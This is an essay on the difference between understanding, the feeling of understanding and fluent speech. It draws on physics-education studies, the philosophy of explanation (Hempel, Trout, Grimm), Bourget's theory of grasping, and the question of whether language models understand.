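# Understanding, the feeling of understanding, and fluent speech

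## Understanding, feeling that one understands, and speaking fluently

Understanding is a grasp of how things fit together, such as what a sentence means, why a bridge collapsed, or how an economy works. It usually comes with a feeling of understanding, which people can also have when they have not understood. People who understand something also tend to speak or write about it fluently, producing well-formed, fitting language with ease. Because the three often occur together, people take the feeling as proof that they understand something, and another person's fluent speech as proof that the person does. Philosophers and psychologists have long doubted both inferences. Whether the second is sound has also become a practical question, now that computer systems write fluently on almost any subject.

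### A student, a definition and a spring

A physics student who has worked with acceleration for some weeks might define it at once, and correctly, as the rate at which velocity changes with time. The student is then asked for the acceleration of a weight bobbing up and down on a spring, at the lowest point, where it stops for an instant before rising. The student confidently answers that it is zero because the speed is zero. That is wrong, and the student could have worked out the right answer from the definition alone. The weight is moving down just before the lowest point and up just after it, so its velocity is changing and its acceleration points upward.

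The student is imaginary, but the mistake is common. In *Facilitation of Scientific Concept Learning by Interpretation Procedures and Diagnosis*, Labudde, Reif and Quinn (1986) put the spring question to six Berkeley students who had been using the concept for several weeks, and five of them answered zero. Across five such questions, none of which needed any calculation, the six gave fully correct answers 40% of the time. Six volunteers is a small sample, but Reif and Allen (1992), in *Cognition for interpreting scientific concepts*, later found much the same among novices. Their knowledge of acceleration was in disconnected fragments, which they often could not apply even when they stated them correctly. Some experienced scientists also made mistakes.

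The confidence is common too. In *Confessions of a converted lecturer*, Mazur (2007), a Harvard physicist, recalls reading that all students can recite Newton's third law after a couple of months of physics. By this law, two bodies push on each other equally hard, yet Mazur read that many students still firmly believe a heavy truck pushes harder on a light car than the car pushes back. Mazur doubted that this was true of Harvard students and gave them the test. One asked whether to answer as taught or "by the way I think about these things". Mazur then put a standard circuit calculation and a plain question about the same concepts on a midterm exam. On the plain question, 39% of the class did substantially worse than on the calculation, and only 9% did better. Mazur writes that such students believe they have mastered the material until their recipe fails on a new problem. This is a teacher's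 observation, since the exam did not measure confidence. In Harvard Magazine's *Eric Mazur on new interactive teaching techniques*, Mazur partly blames clear lectures, which create "the illusion of learning for learners".

David Hammer, then a graduate student at Berkeley, studied the feeling of understanding more directly by interviewing five physics students five times each over a semester. The review chapter *Background* reprints some of the transcripts. A student whom Hammer calls Liza almost always said that she understood the lecture or the reading. When Hammer asked why the acceleration of something moving in a circle points inward, she could answer only that the lecturer had said so. When he asked whether it made sense, she laughed and said she hadn't thought about it. She finished the course with a B+. Her classmate Ellen, who got a B, could apply the prescribed method to a problem,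 but when Hammer asked whether she could do it, she said no: "I can pretend to." Both women could produce the right words and symbols, and neither could say why the formulas held, but only Liza felt that she understood.

### Sentences, reasons and subjects

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* distinguishes linguistic understanding, which is competence with words and their meanings, from understanding why something is so, and both of these from understanding a subject such as mechanics or politics. The student with the spring has a fair amount of linguistic understanding and could paraphrase the definition or translate it into French, but does not understand why the weight accelerates at the bottom of its path. Mechanics as a subject is a system of interdependent parts, which a person may understand to a greater or lesser degree.

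Knowing a fact is easier than understanding why it holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) points out that a person can know that it is raining by opening their eyes, yet have no idea why. To understand even a spilled cup of coffee, a person has to connect it with something else, such as the knee that jostled the table.

One of the six Berkeley students passed from knowing to understanding in the course of the experiment. Asked about a car rounding a bend at steady speed, this student answered correctly that the acceleration points to the inside of the curve, offered a muddled reason, and fell back on remembering it from class. The experimenter then taught a procedure:

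1. Draw an arrow for the car's velocity at the moment in question.
2. Draw a second arrow for its velocity slightly later.
3. Find the change from the first arrow to the second.
4. Divide that change by the time between them.

On a bend the two arrows are equally long but point in different directions, and the change from one to the other points into the bend. The student said this made "perfect sense" and added, "I didn't realize why it did before." The student had answered correctly about the car both times, but now also knew the reason. "Perfect sense" describes a feeling, which Liza also had. The student then used the point correctly four times without any sign of doubt, which is stronger evidence of understanding. After the whole course of instruction, in which the students also reviewed their own mistakes, the group's correct answers rose from 40% to about 95%. Reif concedes in *Scientific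 approaches to science education* that nobody checked whether the gain lasted.

People arguing about understanding can easily slide from one kind to another. Philosophers of science who distrust the sense of understanding are concerned with understanding-why, because they worry about the satisfaction that an explanation gives. Experiments in which people overrate how well they can explain a zip or a lock also concern understanding-why, as do questions about what would change if some factor had been different. The Chinese Room, John Searle's story of a person who answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook, concerns the understanding of sentences, as do clinical cases of people whose speech is better than their comprehension. A student who gets a poor grade and says "I thought I understood this subject" is talking about a whole subject, and is also conceding that feeling comfortable with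 it was not enough. The dispute over language models involves all three kinds, and a system could do well on one and badly on another.

### Continuing a prompt

A language model is an AI system that its developers first train to predict the next piece of text, which is a word or part of a word. The system starts with a text called the prompt and computes a probability for every piece in its vocabulary. It picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the end, and repeats the process with the longer text, a hundred or more times for a paragraph. During the first training, the developers run the system over an enormous body of writing and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers, the parameters, to make the piece that actually came next more probable. Continuing a prompt therefore means producing what usually follows a given text or question, regardless of what else the speaker understands. People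 do this too, for instance when they finish a proverb without thinking about it.

GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, is a plain example. Kahn (2022) wrote in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* that, if asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might well reply with similar requests, such as to explain climate change or the big bang to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable guess about text, since the prompt could easily appear in a list of exercises. OpenAI's Jan Leike said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was guessing at a pattern as if the prompt were "text on a random webpage".

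Further training changes how the system continues a prompt. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes how the company paid people to write good answers to customers' prompts and to rank several outputs. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings, then tuned GPT-3 to score well by it. The new version, InstructGPT, answered the moon question with two plain clauses about people going to the Moon and sending back pictures. It still wrote one piece at a time, but the training had changed which pieces were probable. This stage used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the first training, and OpenAI suggests that it mostly "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. If so, GPT-3's list of requests was poor evidence that it couldn't tell a six-year-old about the Moon.

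Developers no longer rely on human examples alone. Anthropic has its Claude models write conversations and responses for further training, and rank possible responses. Training can affect behavior beyond the kind of text in the training set. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a model on a small set of chats in which users received advice about ethical dilemmas, and the model's rate of harmful conduct fell to zero in a test where it had to act by itself through software tools.

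Calling a system a next-word predictor describes what it outputs but not how it arrives at the prediction. A correct definition from the system also reveals little about that process. The seven models in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but then often failed to use them.

### A table and a formula

Suppose a text breaks off after the words "in two seconds a dropped stone falls". One system might supply the number because it has the number in store, another because it works the number out. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, build a thought experiment on this contrast. Their first system, LOOK-UP, holds a table of observed falls: so many seconds, such a distance. The second, EQUATION, computes

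d = 0.5 × g × t²

where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the ground. For two seconds it gives 19.6 metres, and for four seconds four times as much.

On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. EQUATION does worse because its formula ignores air resistance, which affected the recorded falls. Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who accept both scores but disagree about which system better understands falling objects. Dr Benchmark chooses LOOK-UP because it scored higher, while Dr Decode chooses EQUATION because its internal workings capture something of the process that produced the data.

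Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode agree on the scores but disagree about what a score is, so more runs of the same test would not help them. For Dr Benchmark, the score is at least part of what understanding consists in. Dr Decode treats it as useful but sometimes misleading evidence of understanding, much as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever but not the fever itself. The same difference lies behind arguments over exams. A high mark on the bar exam is good evidence of legal understanding in a human candidate, who will normally have studied cases and picked up related skills along the way. GPT-4 scored in the top 10%, but its mark may not be good evidence of legal understanding, because whatever links the two in people may be missing.

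Chen and colleagues sort views of machine understanding into two core accounts, one based on internal models and one on abilities, and two requirements that can be added to either. Each has different implications for the table and the formula.

- **Internal models.** EQUATION wins. It represents how distance depends on time, and LOOK-UP only lists pairs of numbers. The difficulty is to say which internal properties count, and what to make of ones that do no work. Few people would credit someone with understanding Newton's law of gravitation who kept misapplying it, even if a brain scan found the law encoded there.
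- **Abilities.** The verdict depends on the test. Ask about a time that is missing from the table and LOOK-UP fails where EQUATION succeeds, so an ability account that cares about new cases also favours the formula. Its difficulty is to get from a finite set of answers to a general ability. Does EQUATION understand falling objects, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum?
- **History.** Some hold that a model or ability must have come about through the right contact with its object. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, it has such contact, though with a narrow range of falls. The example leaves EQUATION's past open.
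- **Experience.** Others require that there be something it feels like to understand. This gives no ready way of telling the two systems apart.

Dr Benchmark's position is therefore weaker than the scores suggest. It holds only if this one test is all that matters, and most people who judge understanding by performance also want to see good performance on unfamiliar cases. A table so large that it has an entry for every question anyone will ever ask is a harder case. The philosopher Ned Block proposed a machine of roughly this kind, which might mimic intelligence by retrieval alone. No test that anyone actually runs could distinguish such a table from the formula, and here the two core accounts do lead to different conclusions, unless the ability account counts answers to questions that nobody asks.

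The Berkeley students were much like LOOK-UP. Labudde and colleagues found that the students recalled ready-made rules ("if the velocity is zero, the acceleration is zero") and applied them with little further thought. Of 27 such rules, 20 were wrong or misapplied, or left the student unsure. Learning to compare two velocities gave the students something closer to EQUATION, a single procedure that covers cases they had never seen.

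### The rival accounts

The most sceptical view holds that the sense of understanding is only a feeling. The philosophers Carl Hempel and J. D. Trout distrusted this feeling because bad explanations can produce it as readily as good ones. The experience account concerns grasping, which means taking in a fact or connection rather than only believing or repeating it. It holds that grasping consists in having the content in conscious experience, whereas Chen and colleagues' scheme requires experience only in addition to something else. The ability account holds that understanding something is being able to do certain things with it, such as explain, predict and apply it. This idea owes much to Ludwig Wittgenstein's view of meaning as use. The structure account identifies understanding with the knowledge or internal model that produces those abilities. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding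 in Deep Learning Systems*, adapts this account to machines by requiring that the system contain an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, connects to its object in a stable way and supports reliable prediction.

Evidence can help settle some of the disagreements between these accounts. One is whether the feeling of understanding tracks performance. If people who feel that they understand usually do better when tested, the sceptic has dismissed a useful signal. Another is whether people can speak well without understanding. This would challenge the ability account most, because speaking aptly is itself an ability. If some people speak well but understand little, defenders of that account have to say which further abilities count towards understanding, and why.

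Whether speakers can tell by introspection that they understand something depends on what grasping is. Introspection here means access to one's own present mental or internal states that outsiders lack. If grasping is a conscious experience, it seems that speakers should be able to notice it or its absence. If it is an ability, they have to try it to find out, much as an examiner would have to ask. If it is an internal structure, introspection may not reach it at all. Much of what experts know is tacit, as Reif observes, like the grammar that native speakers follow without being able to state its rules.

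## The case that the sense of understanding is only a feeling

Carl Hempel's account of explanation, which dominated the philosophy of science in the mid-twentieth century, makes no reference to anyone's feelings. It treats an explanation as an argument whose premises state one or more laws of nature and the circumstances of the case, and whose conclusion describes the event to be explained. For example, someone might say that a rainbow appeared over a lawn sprinkler because the droplets reflected and refracted the sunlight. This is a shortened argument of the same kind, with the laws of optics left out. Whether the conclusion follows from the premises is a matter of logic. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel leaves it to psychology whether a listener finds the argument comprehensible. He compares this to mathematics, where logicians can define a valid proof without describing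 how mathematicians write one.

Hempel's reason was that bad explanations can satisfy people. In a 1966 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Hempel grants that an answer may resolve someone's perplexity and give them "a sense of having attained some understanding", yet be useless to science because nobody can test it. A conspiracy theory, for example, can give its believers this sense of understanding.

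Hempel still used the word "understanding", however. Hempel wrote that an explanation gives people good reason to expect the event, and in that sense lets them understand why it happened. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, objects that expecting something is different from understanding it. A falling barometer gives people good reason to expect a storm but doesn't help them understand why the storm comes. Friedman also thinks that understanding can be psychological without being a matter of taste. Rational belief is psychological too, yet if some evidence makes a belief rational, it does so for everyone.

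### Explaining the strange by the familiar

The feeling that Hempel distrusted was largely one of familiarity, which the physicist Percy Bridgman made central to explanation. He held that to explain a situation is to reduce it to elements that people already take for granted, "so our curiosity rests". This fits some well-known cases, such as when physicists explain the pressure of a gas by comparing its molecules to billiard balls, which everybody has seen bounce. The philosopher William Dray similarly thought that we can explain the length of shadows because we imagine light as something that travels and that a wall can stop.

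Friedman replies that modern physicists mostly explain familiar things by unfamiliar ones. Everyone has seen a mirror reflect light and water bend it, but the explanation involves electromagnetic waves, which are much less familiar. People also don't understand everything they are used to; most refrigerator owners, for example, don't understand how a refrigerator works. The dark night sky is very familiar, but astronomers came to find it puzzling, because the whole sky would be bright in an endless, unchanging universe full of stars.

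Bridgman's theory might still hold if familiarity depends on a person's training. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, points out that a finding that baffles the public may give a scientist the feeling that the pieces of a puzzle have fallen into place. But an astrologer can have the same feeling when a quarrel fits the position of Mars. If "familiar" only means fitting what a person already believes, then familiarity is no more reliable than those beliefs.

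### Trout's argument

Trout, a philosopher at Loyola University Chicago, took the suspicion further by asking where the feeling comes from. People seldom have a formal test for explanations, so they accept one when it feels right. The philosopher Charles Peirce compared this to working a key back and forth in a lock until it turns. Once an explanation feels right, people tend to stop looking, so if it is wrong they are unlikely to find the right one. Trout sees the main danger in this resting of curiosity, which Bridgman treated as the essence of explanation.

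Trout treats the feeling of understanding as a kind of confidence, and people's confidence regularly exceeds their accuracy. In a 1977 study, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people about common causes of death in the United States and how sure they were of their answers. When people gave odds of 100 to 1 that they were right, they should have been wrong about 1% of the time, but they were wrong 27% of the time. Even at odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, they were wrong 10% to 15% of the time. Other researchers have found overconfidence even in physicists, economists and demographers reasoning about their own subjects.

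Hindsight adds to people's confidence that they understand events. Before President Nixon went to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as Nixon meeting Mao. After the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for outcomes they thought had happened, and lower for outcomes they thought had not. When asked three to six months later, 84% showed this bias.

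People who explain an event already know how it turned out, which can make the outcome seem inevitable. In an example Trout borrows from the psychologist Robyn Dawes, investigators of a plane crash find a tired crew, bad weather and a muddled radio message, and the crash then seems bound to have happened. But crews are often tired and the weather is often bad, so these facts would have been little use for predicting the crash. Trout also suggests a trick to play on colleagues who say they knew an experiment's result all along. The trick is to tell them that a person is more likely to help a stranger when more people are present, wait for them to explain why this is obvious, and then tell them that the experiment found the opposite.

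Trout's historical examples are people who felt sure and were wrong. The alchemists must have felt that they understood. Galen, the ancient physician, attributed melancholy to black bile. Ptolemy thought it pointless to ask why heavy things fall towards the centre of the universe, because he believed observation had so clearly established that the earth was there. Copernicus, who put the sun at the centre, wrote that the mind "shudders" at the alternatives. He was right that the earth goes round the sun, but his aversion to the alternatives was not evidence for it.

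People can also learn without the feeling of understanding. In some speech experiments, listeners heard a series of words in different voices over several days. They thought they were learning only the words, but they later recognised those words faster and with fewer mistakes when the same people spoke them. Trout counts this ability as a form of understanding.

Trout concludes that the feeling is a valid cue only when the explanation is accurate, and doubts that it adds anything even then. Trout also expects people to resist this conclusion in their own case. Admissions officers predict applicants' performance less accurately after an unstructured interview than they would without one, and simple statistical formulas predict it better than the officers do. Many officers keep interviewing because they trust their own impressions of applicants. They rarely find out that they were wrong, since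 they cannot see how rejected applicants would have done.

### Three different conclusions

It is easy to draw three conclusions from this argument without noticing that they differ:

- The feeling of understanding is not understanding.
- The feeling is poor evidence of understanding.
- The word "understanding" names nothing beyond the feeling.

Finding people who have the feeling of understanding without understanding, or the reverse, is enough to show that the two are different. Galen clearly had the feeling without the understanding. The listeners are a less clear case of understanding without the feeling, since recognising a voice may not count as understanding. But Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, agrees that people sometimes understand something without any accompanying feeling.

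Trout's other critics also accept the distinction. Grimm (2005), in *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*, imagines a man who thinks the CIA is behind everything suspicious. One morning his tap water tastes funny, and he immediately "sees" that the CIA is responsible. This feels to him just like understanding, but Grimm says he only seems to understand.

### How much the feeling is worth as evidence

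Examples like these cannot show that the feeling is poor evidence, because that depends on how often it comes with right explanations as well as wrong ones. Suppose a person considers 100 explanations, 50 of them right, and has the feeling about 45 of the right ones and 30 of the wrong ones. Of the 75 explanations that feel right, 45 are right, or 60%. The person is misled 30 times, but relying on the feeling is still better than picking explanations at random, which would be right 50% of the time. The alchemists, Galen and Ptolemy are all examples of the feeling coming with a wrong explanation, and more such examples would not show how often it comes with a right one.

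Overconfidence does not settle the matter either, because confidence can be too high and still vary with accuracy, just as a thermometer that always reads three degrees too high can still show which of two days is warmer. In the figures that Trout cites, people were right 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and 85% to 90% of the time when they gave odds of 10,000 to 1 or more. They were far too confident, but they were right more often when they were more confident. Trout holds that the feeling of understanding should at least correlate with the accuracy of explanations. Confidence meets a similar standard here, though only for plain questions of fact.

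Ylikoski complains that Trout cites no studies of how people judge explanations. Trout relies instead on a general human bias towards overconfidence, which some psychologists have disputed on theoretical and methodological grounds. Experiments in which people overrate how well they can explain everyday devices are better evidence, and they do not depend on the general bias. Ylikoski also defends the habit of stopping when an explanation feels right. Understanding anything completely would take a huge amount of time, so people need some signal that they know enough to get by, even if that signal is sometimes wrong.

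Grimm asks whose feeling of understanding is supposed to be unreliable, and about what. Ptolemy was wrong about the heavens but presumably often right about why a horse was limping or a fire would not catch. People with cataracts see badly, but this does not make human eyesight unreliable. Similarly, the alchemists' mistakes may not make the human ability to find causes unreliable. Grimm cites experiments in which the psychologist Alison Gopnik and colleagues showed children a machine that lit up and played music when someone put certain objects in it. Children as young as two quickly worked out which objects set it off. In a study by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, adults were good at working out which of three imaginary aliens was reading the others' minds, and they did much better when they could change the aliens' thoughts themselves. These experiments measured whether people found the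 right cause, not whether they felt that they had, so they support the reliability of the feeling only if people usually have it when they find the right cause.

Grimm thinks people's ability to find causes is reliable provided that their background beliefs are largely true, the data are good and varied, and they use the data carefully. He does not conclude that they can simply trust their sense of having found a cause. Both tasks were so unusual that false beliefs had little chance to interfere, but in ordinary life they often do. Ptolemy was so sure the earth stood still that he ruled out from the start any explanation on which it moved. People can also be careless with good data. Someone who sees 100 people take a new remedy and get over their colds within a week may "see" that the remedy works, without checking how long colds last untreated.

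This is close to Trout's view that the feeling tracks the truth only when people have a good theory. Trout and Grimm differ over whether the feeling is useful in that case, and Grimm has the better argument. A mechanic who knows a lot about engines still has to decide which of several faults is making a particular engine stall. The feeling that one of them fits may well point to the right fault before the mechanic has checked. But the mechanic can't use the feeling to judge whether those beliefs about engines are true, because the man who blames the CIA has the same feeling.

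According to Cognition and Culture's *Explanations as orgasms*, Gopnik holds that people feel a curious "hmm" that sends them looking for an explanation, and an agreeable "aha" when they find one. Gopnik compares the "aha" to an orgasm. As Grimm retells the idea, sexual pleasure encourages people to reproduce, and the pleasure of explanation encourages them to find out how things depend on each other, which helps them control their surroundings. If so, the feeling can be useful without being right every time, just as sex can serve reproduction without always leading to a child. But people can also settle for any explanation that gives them the pleasure, whether or not it is true.

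Grimm is sympathetic but calls the evolutionary part a "just-so story". Cognition and Culture questions Gopnik's view of children as little scientists who revise their theories of the world. The idea that a feeling drives the search doesn't depend on the evolutionary story or on that view of children. Liquin and Lombrozo, in *Explanation-Seeking Curiosity in Childhood*, also treat children's curiosity about explanations as an emotional drive, and think it helps them learn.

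### Whether there is anything beyond the feeling

Some philosophers take Trout to believe that understanding is only a feeling. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge*, counts Trout among those who call it merely a "subjective feeling", and Ylikoski thinks Trout wants to give up the notion of understanding. The philosopher of science Henk de Regt (2004), in *Making sense of understanding*, reads Trout as denouncing understanding as irrelevant to knowledge, if not dangerous. Trout, in *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation*, calls this a fundamental misinterpretation that ignores the difference between genuine and counterfeit understanding.

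Trout is right about this. The original article describes understanding as a cluster of intellectual virtues and concludes that it must consist in something other than a subjective sense. The argument also depends on the distinction between understanding and the sense of it. If Galen's understanding was counterfeit, he failed to achieve something, and we can call that "understanding".

A more determined sceptic could answer that Galen only lacked a true explanation, and that "understanding" names nothing beyond accurate explanations and pleasant feelings. But people can have an accurate explanation without understanding it. Liza, the physics student who could only cite her lecturer, was in much this position. Trout mentions a sense of "understand" in which someone can know Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of air to its pressure, and still not understand why planes fly. Trout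 says that this person lacks a certain feeling. On Grimm's account, the person would also have to grasp the principle and apply it to the details of the plane, which takes more than a feeling.

De Regt argues that understanding depends on scientists' skill in using theories. Hempel's rainbow example shows why skill might matter. To explain the rainbow, someone has to choose the right laws of optics, decide which facts about the droplets are relevant, and work out what follows. A student could know all the laws and be unable to do this. Trout objects that de Regt's account obscures the nature of scientific explanation. An explanation does not become more accurate because a scientist gets better at using it. But accuracy is a standard for explanations, and a person who has an accurate one may still have to learn how to use it.

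## The case that grasping is a conscious experience

Someone can have an accurate explanation without grasping it. On the experience account, such a person lacks a conscious experience of what the explanation describes. This experience differs from the pleasant feeling that Trout distrusted because it varies with its content, as seeing red differs from seeing green. The pleasant feeling is much the same whether a person has just understood an engine or come to believe a conspiracy theory.

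Such experiences are phenomenally conscious, meaning there is something it is like to have them, as there is something it is like to smell coffee or stub a toe. Many mental states are not conscious in this way. A person in dreamless sleep may still believe tomorrow is Tuesday, but there is nothing it is like for them to believe it.

### The French broadcast

The philosopher Galen Strawson argues that understanding is itself something people experience. In his example, which Smithies (2013) retells in *The Nature of Cognitive Phenomenology*, Jack speaks only English, Jacques speaks only French, and both are listening to the same news broadcast on French television. The same sounds reach both men, but their experiences of listening differ, and the obvious explanation is that only Jacques understands. In the abstract of a later lecture, *Cognitive phenomenology*, Strawson describes conscious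 experience as "cognitive in character, through and through". It includes the experience of words as meaning something, which people have when they think, read or listen.

Sceptics agree that the two men have different experiences, but they explain the difference without any experience of meaning. Jesse Prinz, in the National Humanities Center's *Does Consciousness Outstrip Sensation?* (2010), holds that consciousness is "restricted to the senses". The broadcast probably sounds different to Jacques, who hears separate words where Jack hears an almost unbroken stream. Jacques also hears differences between speech sounds that Jack may miss, much as "raw" and "law" sound different to English speakers and the same to Japanese speakers. He may also repeat a phrase in inner speech, picture a flooded village the newsreader mentions, and feel sorry for its residents.

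Peter Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet add attention to this list. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Phenomenology*, they discuss an expert on sparrows who notices things about the birds that a novice misses. Her knowledge may only direct her attention, in which case her experience is still entirely visual. Michael Tye and Briggs Wright likewise explain what thinking is like in terms of images, inner speech, bodily sensations and emotions.

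Strawson's defenders reply by pointing to ambiguous sentences. Someone who says "This curry is hot" may mean that it is spicy or that it has just come off the stove. A listener can switch from one meaning to the other, and the experience seems to change, although the sounds, words and grammar stay the same. The listener may imagine a burning tongue or rising steam, but Smithies sees no compelling reason to think this always happens. An Aha experience could not explain the change either, because the listener understands the sentence both times.

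A sceptic can still deny that anything changes except the images. Careful philosophers who have examined their own experience disagree about what they find, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the possibility that people differ. Smithies also suggests that hearing a meaning might be a kind of perception. The brain already does a lot of processing to sort a continuous range of noises into distinct speech sounds, and most people would call the result hearing. If hearing a meaning counts too, then all consciousness could be sensory, as Prinz claims, and people could still experience meaning, as Strawson claims.

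Even so, it would not follow that understanding consists in this experience. Jacques might interpret the words by an unconscious process and have the experience as a result. In *Mental Reality*, Strawson accepts that people's ability to interpret speech seems to rest on unconscious processes. The experience account therefore needs a further argument, and the philosopher David Bourget has offered one.

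### Bourget's four cases

Bourget, in *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding*, begins with the difference between believing something and grasping it. Everyone knows that life is short, but most people arguably don't grasp it, and those who do may spend their time differently. Four imaginary people illustrate the change:

- Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and cannot even imagine colours. She knows that ripe tomatoes are red. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she grasps what she already knew.
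- Tara, who is twelve and good at maths, has read that the sun's volume is 1.3 million times the earth's. She believes this and can reason about it, but she only takes in how big the sun is when she finds a scale drawing.
- Annie loves animals and eats meat. She knows how farms and slaughterhouses treat animals and can tell anyone who asks. A visit to a slaughterhouse teaches her no new general facts, but she decides to become a vegetarian.
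- Sue, a philosophy student, can define a technical term, supervenience, but cannot answer a tricky question about it. After much more training she meets the question again, takes in the whole claim at once and sees that it is true.

Bourget treats "grasping" as a natural kind term rather than trying to work out what people mean by it. Such a term refers to whatever natural feature the clear examples share, even if nobody yet knows what that feature is. "Fish" works this way. Whales look like fish, and people who know no marine biology may call them fish, but whales are too different inside to be fish. Bourget uses this comparison against people who find it natural to say that language models understand. Intuitions about far-fetched cases also count for little on this method, because they only reflect people's current theories of grasping.

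The method works only if the four cases have something important in common. Mary gains a sensation and Sue gains skill in argument, so English speakers might be using "now I get it" for two quite different changes. Bourget admits that the cases may not look deeply alike at first and asks readers to judge the theory by how well it explains all four.

In its simplest form, the theory is that to grasp something at a given moment is to have it as the content of an experience. Mary grasps that something is red when she experiences something as red. This version is too strict to cover Tara's case, because she cannot experience the sun and the earth themselves or a ratio of exactly 1.3 million. Bourget doubts that people can experience electrons, galaxies, contracts or even iPhones, since they can experience at most an iPhone's shape. People can experience roughly the things that our prehistoric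 ancestors often had to think about, and little beyond them.

Bourget therefore allows for degrees of grasping. He counts as a part of what a thought is about anything that a person would have to experience in order to experience the whole. Squareness is part of a square next to a circle, because nobody can experience the whole without experiencing squareness. A person's grasp is more complete when their experience captures more of these parts and captures them more closely. Tara experiences one ball as vastly bigger than another, which is close to one part of the fact about the sun.

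The experience also has to belong to the thought. Someone who thinks about the sun while happening to notice a football beside a pea has not grasped anything about the sun. Tara's thought is more like "the sun is this much bigger", and the drawing supplies the "this much". Mary still grasps what red is like when she is asleep, so Bourget also counts dispositions to have the right experiences, provided that the thought gets its content from them.

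### The argument against inference

The main rival view, a form of the ability account, explains grasping by the conclusions a person can draw. In *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, Bourget (2015) asks which conclusions count. Every statement has infinitely many consequences, and a human brain can draw only finitely many. If grasp is the proportion of consequences a person can draw, then everyone's grasp of everything is zero. If grasp instead depends on what a perfect reasoner could infer, everyone grasps everything completely. This is a serious problem for a theory that counts consequences, but less serious for one that names a few particular abilities, as the philosopher Alison Hills's does.

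Bourget also describes people who can draw plenty of conclusions without grasping. Anyone who knows that the sun's volume is about 1.412 × 10¹⁸ cubic kilometres can infer, for example, that the sun is bigger than a house. But Bourget thinks that if the exponent were 19, making the volume ten times as large, nothing else in the person's mind would be different. Knut Nordby, a vision scientist who had no colour vision, knew the physics and physiology of colour thoroughly but wrote that none of it could help him "understand the true nature of colours".

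In other cases people seem to grasp something without being able to infer much. Someone who looks at a sheet of paper takes in its shape perfectly, even if they cannot work out that two identical triangles would make the same rectangle. This example is less convincing because it may show only that the person sees the shape. A geometry teacher would not say that a pupil understood rectangles if the pupil could draw no conclusions about them.

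Bourget's last objection is that treating grasping as an ability makes some informative explanations trivial. Jane, a smoker, has known for years that smoking is dangerous, and quits when a colleague gets lung cancer. It seems informative to say that she quit because she finally grasped the danger. But if grasping the danger just is being disposed to reason and act accordingly, the explanation is that she became disposed to act because she became disposed to act. An ability theorist could answer that such explanations still give some information, if only a little. For example, saying that a pianist played a piece well because she can play it rules out a fluke. They could also look for whatever produces the ability, as the structure account does.

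Mary and Tara are the best cases for Bourget, since neither seems to get much better at reasoning. Mary might even reason worse for a while, because the colours would distract her. Annie and Sue look more like cases for the other side, because Annie starts to act on what she knows and Sue solves a problem she couldn't solve before.

Bourget attributes Annie's change of behaviour to her grasp. At the slaughterhouse she feels miserable on the cows' behalf, and her misery is similar enough to theirs to become part of her thought about what eating meat involves. It also makes eating meat feel wrong, and people find it very hard to do what feels wrong. Her decision is rational, although she has learned nothing new, because she now thinks of her reasons in a form that can move her as they should have before.

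A simpler explanation is that Annie was upset. Bourget agrees that people sometimes change their behaviour out of emotion alone, but stipulates that Annie is not one of them. In the earlier paper, Bourget argued that emotion itself needs explaining. Pictures of a few poor people move donors more than statistics about millions, although the statistics contain far more information. Bourget's explanation is that donors can grasp what the pictures show but not the numbers. But people might respond more strongly to faces than to numbers however well they grasp either, so the example doesn't support one explanation over the other.

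Sue's question is whether a god that exists necessarily, if there is one, supervenes on the number of stars. Facts of one kind supervene on facts of another if no two possible worlds differ in the first without differing in the second. A god that exists necessarily exists in every possible world, so no two worlds with equally many stars differ in whether it exists, and the answer is yes. The question is tricky because the number of stars has no influence on the god.

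According to Bourget, Sue probably talks herself through these steps in inner speech. She experiences the logical structure of the claim, which is what matters here, though she doesn't experience a god or any stars. Her training taught her to hold that structure in mind. One could object that the same reasoning might have happened unconsciously. Bourget replies that this is easy to imagine but irrelevant, because the theory is about how people like Sue actually reason, and they do it in conscious verbal memory.

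This is the least persuasive of the four. Training gave Sue new experiences and a new ability together, and nothing in the story shows that her grasp consists in those experiences. Bourget also accepts that students come to grasp abstract mathematics by doing many exercises, and explains that the exercises help them call up partial images, such as a flat picture of a space with many dimensions. Bourget calls a lasting grasp of this sort "akin to an inferential ability". Here the two theories are much closer than they were over Mary.

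### What Tara gains from the drawing

Tara can learn a lot about the sun's size before she sees any picture. The volume of a ball grows with the cube of its diameter, so if the sun is D times as wide as the earth,

D³ = 1,300,000, and D is about 109.

If she draws the earth as a dot one millimetre wide, the sun has to be a disc about eleven centimetres wide. She can work this out in her head or with a calculator, so an accurate drawing gives her no new number, but it still seems to give her something.

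Motivation is unlikely to explain the difference the drawing makes to Tara. Annie and Jane had reason to act on what they grasped, but Tara doesn't need to do anything about the size of the sun. Of Bourget's cases, hers best separates grasping from motivation, because her grasp can't seem better just because her behaviour has changed.

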